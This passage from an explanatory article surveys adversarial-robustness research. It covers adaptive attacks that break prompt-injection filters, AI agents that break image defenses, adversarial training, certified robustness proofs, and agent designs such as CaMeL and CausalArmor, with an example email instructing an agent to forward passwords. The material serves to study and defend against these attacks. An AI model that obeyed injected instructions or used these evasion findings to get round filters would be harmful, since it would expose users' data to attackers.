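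In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested twelve such defenses with attacks adapted to each one. The team included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses. Against one model trained to ignore injected instructions, the success rate rose from 2% on a standard test to 96% with the new attacks. Of four filters that screen text for attacks, three failed more than 90% of the time and the fourth failed 71% of the time.

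Nasr and colleagues gave the attackers plenty of computing power and sometimes access to a filter's confidence scores. Their figures therefore show that a capable attacker can break these defenses, but not how often attackers do so in practice. They thought filters were still worth having against unsophisticated attackers. They also thought adaptive testing of language-model defenses was worse than it had been for image defenses a decade earlier.

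People were still better than programs at finding weaknesses. Nasr and colleagues ran an online contest with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of tasks, the contestants collectively beat the defenses every time, while an automated search succeeded 69% of the time. The comparison favors the humans because it combines the successes of hundreds of people but uses only one program.

### Can AI do the testing?

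In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues wrote that nobody could automate adaptive attacks, because each defense needs its own analysis. AI agents that read code and write programs put that claim in doubt. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents could break 75 image defenses. Of these, 24 came from Carlini's self-study course and 51 from research projects, either as original code or as reimplementations by others. An agent succeeded if it cut a model's accuracy to less than half.

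An agent using Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the 24 course defenses but few of the others, where the paper gives its success rate as both 13% and 17%. The newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 13 of the course defenses and 11 of the other 51, or about 21%. Much of the difficulty was ordinary programming. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got only 31 of the 51 into a form it could work with, and no model broke any of the 16 written for an old version of the TensorFlow library.

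Those results date from early 2025, and coding agents have improved greatly since then, so the results are a poor guide to what agents can do now. Even then, an attempt cost about $0.50 to $4 per defense. If agents can do this work reliably, inventors could seriously attack every defense before publishing it, and reviewers could repeat the test. They would then find many of the breaks before anyone relied on the defense.

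Developers have also begun to use automated attackers in training. In *WARD*, Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a filter that checks web pages for prompt injections while an AI agent browses. Their attacking model records which attempts worked, rewrites its attacks, and adds the successful ones to the filter's training data. Cao and colleagues report that the filter detects nearly all attacks in unfamiliar tests and holds up against adaptive attacks, which are a much harder test than a fixed list of prompts. But the team that built the filter also tested it, as was true of nearly all the defenses that Tramèr and colleagues broke. The result needs confirmation from outsiders trying to break the filter.

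### Whether the breaks add up to progress

Broken defenses could be a sign of health. Cryptographers also learn by breaking one another's proposals, which Draper admired. Tramèr and colleagues believed that no system in use relied on the thirteen defenses they broke. If so, those failures harmed nobody. They also improved the field's habits, since adaptive tests went from rare to routine within three years.

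Researchers can also learn about the models from broken defenses. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a set of guidelines by Carlini, Madry and seven others, treats robustness as a measure of progress separate from ordinary accuracy. A model that outperforms people on normal images can do no better than random guessing under attack, which suggests that it makes decisions very differently from a person.

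The comparison is flawed because cryptography has produced defenses that last. The US government chose the Advanced Encryption Standard from an open contest in 2000, and people still use it widely. Cryptographers also define security against every attacker with a given amount of computing power, as Nasr and colleagues note. Few defenses against adversarial examples have survived. By 2025, according to Carlini and colleagues, researchers had shown more than thirty peer-reviewed defenses to be ineffective, and the best surviving defense from the ICLR group still misclassified more than half of the attacked images.

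Many other defenses have been neither broken nor shown to hold up, because researchers can't get them running to test them or build on them. When Carlini and colleagues searched the literature for their benchmark, they found 211 sufficiently different papers with public code, but could run the defenses from only 46. Most of the rest depended on outdated software or lacked instructions.

The field has mostly accumulated skill at attacking, and even that did not carry over well when it turned to language models. It has been better at copying cryptography's habit of breaking proposed schemes than its habit of keeping the ones that survive. Some of the failed defenses are now in real products. One of the filters that Nasr and colleagues beat was Model Armor, which Google sells.

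Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) are even more pessimistic in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*. They argue that after a decade researchers have largely failed to solve even the problem of small changes to images, and that language models pose harder problems. Nobody has a precise definition of a harmful answer, an attacker can type anything, and companies change their models without notice, which makes results difficult to repeat.

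Some argue that newer models are harder to attack. Rando and colleagues accept that this may be true of typical attacks but see little improvement against the worst ones. Others argue that small changes to images were only ever a practice problem, and that progress looks slower because researchers have moved on to real threats. That may explain the slow progress, but developers still lack a defense they can rely on. Rando and colleagues recommend that researchers who want to advance the science work on narrow, formally defined problems, where they can at least tell whether a defense has worked.

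## What general defenses and proofs can deliver

Defending against small changes to images is among the best-defined problems in the field, and researchers have produced both general defenses and proofs for it. A developer who says a defense is guaranteed to work may mean that the model withstood every attack in a large test. A stronger claim is that no attack within the perturbation budget can succeed, including attacks nobody has invented yet. A model can meet this standard without anyone knowing it, so the best assurance is a proof.

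Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a model labels correctly and for which software can prove that no allowed change alters the label. It sets a floor under the true robust accuracy, while any attack sets a ceiling:

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

The lower bound that a proof sets on a network's accuracy under attack sometimes matches the upper bound set by an actual attack. *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (2026) reports tests of a small network on 200 CIFAR-10 images. With a budget of 1/255 per pixel, the software certified 50% of the images and an attack left 51% correct, so the accuracy under the strongest possible attack is between those figures. At 2/255 both figures were 39.5%, so no future attack within that budget can lower the score on those images. But the network classified only 54% of the clean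 images correctly, and the proofs took about five minutes per image.

Proofs like these would settle Draper's worry about unknown attacks, as long as the attacker stays within the budget. DARPA had asked GARD's theorists for performance bounds "explicitly dependent on threat scenarios and resource constraints", so it also expected any guarantees to be conditional.

### Training against the worst case

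Adversarial training is the best-established general defense. Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it its standard form. The developer looks for weights w that solve

min over w of E[ max over ‖d‖ ≤ e of J(w, x + d, y) ]

where J is the cost, E is the average over images x with labels y, and e is the budget. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, finding the allowed change d that does the most damage. The outer minimum is the developer's problem, choosing weights that keep the average damage low.

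For CIFAR-10, Madry and colleagues allowed each pixel to change by up to 8/255. The computer started from a random change and took seven small steps along the gradient, trimming any change that exceeded the limit. It then adjusted the weights to classify the altered images correctly and repeated the process throughout training.

The formula does not depend on any particular attack. If the worst allowed change to an image does little damage, no other allowed change can do more, however the attacker finds it. But a computer searching for that worst change by following the gradient uphill cannot tell whether there is a higher peak elsewhere. Madry and colleagues restarted the search from 100,000 random points for each of several images and kept arriving at similar losses. They conjectured that attackers using only gradients would not do much better, but acknowledged that isolated worse points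 might exist. Low loss on the training images also does not guarantee low loss on a new one.

Their CIFAR-10 model classified 87.3% of clean images correctly, and 45.8% under their strongest white-box attack. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, lists a version of the model at 44.04% under AutoAttack, a newer set of four attacks. That drop of less than two points is unusually small for a defense from 2017.

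Later models do much better. In April 2026 the best leaderboard entry for the same images and budget had a robust accuracy of 73.71% and a clean accuracy of 93.68%. The leaderboard's organizers, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, write in *RobustBench* that they generally exclude defenses that use randomness or give zero gradients, to keep out those that merely obfuscate gradients. They also invite outsiders to submit adaptive attacks. One entry scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would have put it first, but a tailored attack cut its score to 73.10%. The leading figure is therefore a well-tested upper bound on the model's true robust accuracy.

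DARPA objected in 2019 that adversarial training was slow and limited to one distance, and both objections still hold. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) report in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that the usual ten-step attack makes each round of training take about nine times as much computation. They trained the current leading model, which sorts tiny pictures into ten categories, on 300 million synthetic images. They estimate that matching human performance with existing methods would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors.

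Being limited to one distance matters even without an attacker. In an example from Croce and colleagues, an ordinary model correctly classified 74.4% of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images under heavy simulated fog, while three adversarially trained models got between 22.0% and 38.8% right. Adversarial training helps on average across many kinds of image damage, but a buyer could not have predicted the fog result from the robust accuracy.

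### Proof by majority vote

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, described the contest between attacks and defenses as a "cat-and-mouse game", much as Draper later did, and studied a way to end it. Randomized smoothing makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common label. A small attack shifts every copy by much less than the noise does, so most copies keep their labels.

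Cohen and colleagues proved that the winning label cannot change as long as the attack is smaller than

R = (s/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Here s is the noise level, pA and pB are the probabilities of the two most common labels, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The size of an attack is its Euclidean norm: square the change to every pixel value, add up the squares and take the square root. If s = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, then

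R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64

The proof assumes the worst classifier that could have produced those votes. With two labels, that classifier separates them with a flat boundary perpendicular to the attacker's change. A change of size 0.3 would cut the winning label's share from 90% to Φ(1.28 − 0.3/0.5), or about 75%. At 0.64 the share reaches 50% and the vote is tied. Real networks are usually less fragile than this worst case, but nobody can prove a radius larger than 0.64 from the votes alone.

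The certificate needs no assumptions about how the network works, which is a great advantage over methods that must analyze its layers. It is also very small compared with a sticker. A sticker that covers 50 by 50 pixels and changes each of three color values by 0.5 has size

√(50 × 50 × 3 × 0.5²) ≈ 43

That is nearly 70 times the certified radius, so the proof offers no protection against it. Even the panda attack, whose changes nobody can see, exceeds that radius, because changing 150,000 values by 0.007 each gives a Euclidean size of about 2.7.

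More noise gives a larger radius, but only up to a point. Nobody can calculate the vote shares exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimated them from 100,000 noisy copies, accepting at most a 0.1% chance of a false certificate. Even if all the copies agree, a sample of that size cannot certify a radius much larger than four times the noise level. To cover the sticker, the noise level would have to be about 11 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, and that much noise would completely hide the picture.

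Cohen and colleagues chose the best noise level for each radius on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories:

| Certified radius | Certified accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

Certifying one image took 110 seconds, which was too slow for a car to certify its camera images while driving. An ordinary prediction from 100 copies took 0.15 seconds but came without a certificate.

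### Newer certificates

Some newer networks produce a certificate with almost no extra computation. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) explains that the network needs to process the image only once. Developers limit how quickly the network's output can change, a limit called the Lipschitz constant. Suppose that changing an image by an amount r can move each label's score by at most L·r. If the top label's score leads by m, no other score can match it until the change reaches m/(2L). With a lead of 1 and L = 1, the certified radius is 0.5.

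*LipNeXt* (2026) extends this approach to networks with billions of weights and reports the best results on nearly every measure across three standard image sets. The exception is CIFAR-10 at a Euclidean budget of 108/255, where a 2022 design has a higher certified accuracy of 49.0%. Smoothing has also improved. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) describes a system that removes much of the noise from each copy before classifying it, and reports record certified accuracy for Euclidean changes on three image sets, including ImageNet.

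Proofs are harder to obtain for the budget that RobustBench uses, which lets an attacker change each pixel by up to 8/255. Its list includes a 2020 model with a certified accuracy of 32.24%, and AutoAttack reduced that model's accuracy only to 32.64%. The model's robustness is therefore known almost exactly, but it classifies just 44.73% of clean images correctly. Lipschitz networks have since become the best certified models at this budget, according to *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026). Buyers must still choose between a model with a high score that a better attack might lower and one with a much lower score that no attack within the budget can reduce on the tested images.

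A certificate also applies to only one image at a time. It shows that the label is stable, but the label may still be wrong. It does not protect against poisoned training data either, since a network with a backdoor could give a stable wrong answer.

### Are adversarial examples inevitable?

Draper wanted a theory that covered every attack, but some theorists have argued that no classifier could satisfy one. Their arguments rest on the isoperimetric inequality. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) explains that, in its oldest form, the inequality states that a circle has the shortest perimeter of any shape with a given area. In spaces with thousands of dimensions, a similar rule means that even a small region of errors must lie close to a great many points.

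Suppose inputs consist of n independent values drawn from a standard normal distribution, and a classifier gets 1% of them wrong. Since Φ⁻¹(0.01) = −2.33, at least half of all inputs must lie within a distance of 2.33 of an error, whatever the shape of the error region. A typical input has length √n, or about 387 when n is 150,000. So for at least half of the inputs, an attacker can cause an error with a change of at most about 0.6% of that length. For half of the inputs to be more than 10% of that length from any error, the error rate would have to be below about 10⁻³²⁷.

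The result depends heavily on the assumption that images are random numbers, which real images are not. If 100 hidden features determine what an image shows, the typical length is 10, and a change of 2.33, nearly a quarter of that, might well be visible. Fawzi and others assumed that a smooth process turns normally distributed features into images. According to *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (2018), they showed that no classifier can then resist moderate changes to the features, and that the smoothness limits how much those changes alter the image. In *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018), Shafahi and others reached a similar conclusion without assuming normal distributions, provided that no class of images is packed too tightly into a small region.

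*Adversarial examples from computational constraints* raises the objection that people seem to classify images robustly, so a robust classifier must be possible. It also considers another explanation for adversarial examples, that robust classifiers exist but are too hard to compute. If so, more data alone would not help. Proofs about particular networks are narrower still. Daniely (2025), in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities*, showed that adversarial examples exist for several types of image network with random weights, but the weights of a trained network are not random.

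Bartoldson and colleagues found that people are less reliable than the objection assumes. They projected that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 would level off near 90% even with unlimited computing power. In a small study, they showed people the images that had fooled their best model and estimated that human accuracy would also be about 90%. Some of the attacks had changed the picture so much that the original label no longer fit. The benchmark still counts that label as correct, so a model would have to misclassify these images to get a perfect score.

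All this counts against Draper's most ambitious hope, but it doesn't rule out useful guarantees for small perturbations, and Cohen and colleagues proved some. On the podcast, Draper asked for something more modest, an understanding of "what the limits of the threats are". Inevitability theorems are an early version of that, but their assumptions are still too far from real images for a developer to use them to work out how robust a particular system can become.

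### What robustness costs

Draper told the Open Source Initiative that robustness means losing "a little bit of accuracy". The loss is often larger. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 184 robust models with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design. At the usual limits on how much an attack can change each pixel, the robust models' accuracy on unaltered images averaged 7.6 percentage points lower on CIFAR-10, 8.5 on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many categories as CIFAR-10.

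Cohen and colleagues cite a finding by Tsipras and others that networks with higher robust accuracy tend to have lower clean accuracy. Tsipras and others illustrated the reason with a simple model. Suppose a classifier can use one reliable clue, which is right 95% of the time and cannot be changed by the attacker, and 1,000 weak clues, each of which points toward the right answer by 0.1 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. Averaging the weak clues gives the right answer 99.9% of the time. But an attacker who can shift each weak clue by 0.2 can make them point toward the wrong answer on average, which reduces accuracy to below 0.1%. A classifier that uses only the reliable clue is 95% accurate with or without an attack.

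More training data would not remove this conflict, because the faint clues do help on clean images. But this reasoning depends on useful clues being weak enough for an attacker to reverse within the budget, and how often that is true of real images is an open question. Better training has reduced the loss of accuracy on clean images. RobustBench's leader is only about one point less accurate on them than the ordinary model on the same list. Yet the best ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier in Bunzel's comparison is 99.5% accurate, so the robust leader makes more than twelve times as many mistakes when nobody is attacking. Draper's "little bit" is fair for some systems, but a carmaker would want to know what those extra mistakes were.

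### Limiting what a deceived model can do

DARPA has kept looking for guarantees since GARD. Its Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ) program seeks mathematical guarantees about what AI systems can do, while SABER tests military systems by attacking them. Some researchers working on language models seek a different sort of guarantee. They accept that an attacker may deceive the model, so they design the surrounding software to limit the damage.

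CaMeL, a 2025 design by Debenedetti and others including Carlini and Tramèr, protects AI agents from prompt injection. For example, if a user asks an agent to summarize an email and send the summary to a colleague, one language model receives only the user's request and writes the plan. Another reads the email but cannot act. Ordinary software carries out the plan and checks each step against security rules. If the email contains an instruction to forward the user's passwords, the model that reads it cannot carry it out. An attacker can still corrupt the summary by putting false statements in the email.

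Such designs work best when the software can fix the plan in advance. In *CausalArmor*, Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026) say they could not apply CaMeL and two similar defenses to their test of a shopping assistant, because the user and the agent settle the task in conversation. They also argue that system-level defenses often slow agents down or block legitimate work, even though most requests involve no attack.

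Their own defense, CausalArmor, intervenes only when an agent proposes a risky action, such as sending a message. A smaller model estimates how much less likely the action would be without the user's request, and then without each piece of outside text. If a piece of outside text influences the action more than the request does, another model removes suspicious instructions from that text and the agent tries again. In the shopping test, CausalArmor cut the attack success rate against Gemini 3 Pro from 88.9% to 3.7%. The agent completed 71.0% of ordinary tasks, down from 73.6%, and took 38% longer.

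CausalArmor also comes with a formula. Over T steps with k possible malicious actions, the probability of a successful attack is at most

T · k · exp(−(b + g))

where b measures how strongly the agent prefers the right action when there is no attack, and g how well the cleaning removes the attacker's influence. With ten steps, five malicious actions and b + g = 8, the limit is 1.7%. With b + g = 3 it is 249%, which says nothing. Kim and colleagues assume that both quantities are positive and offer experiments in support, but an attacker's whole aim is to make g as small as possible. The proof therefore moves the uncertainty from the attack to the cleaning model, which is itself a language model that someone might fool.

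The attacker in the shopping test could read the conversation and tailor its instructions, but it was not designed to defeat CausalArmor. Kim and colleagues note that an attacker might spread instructions over several passages so that none stands out. They recommend combining the defense with simpler precautions, such as giving agents only the tools they need and asking users to confirm high-risk actions.
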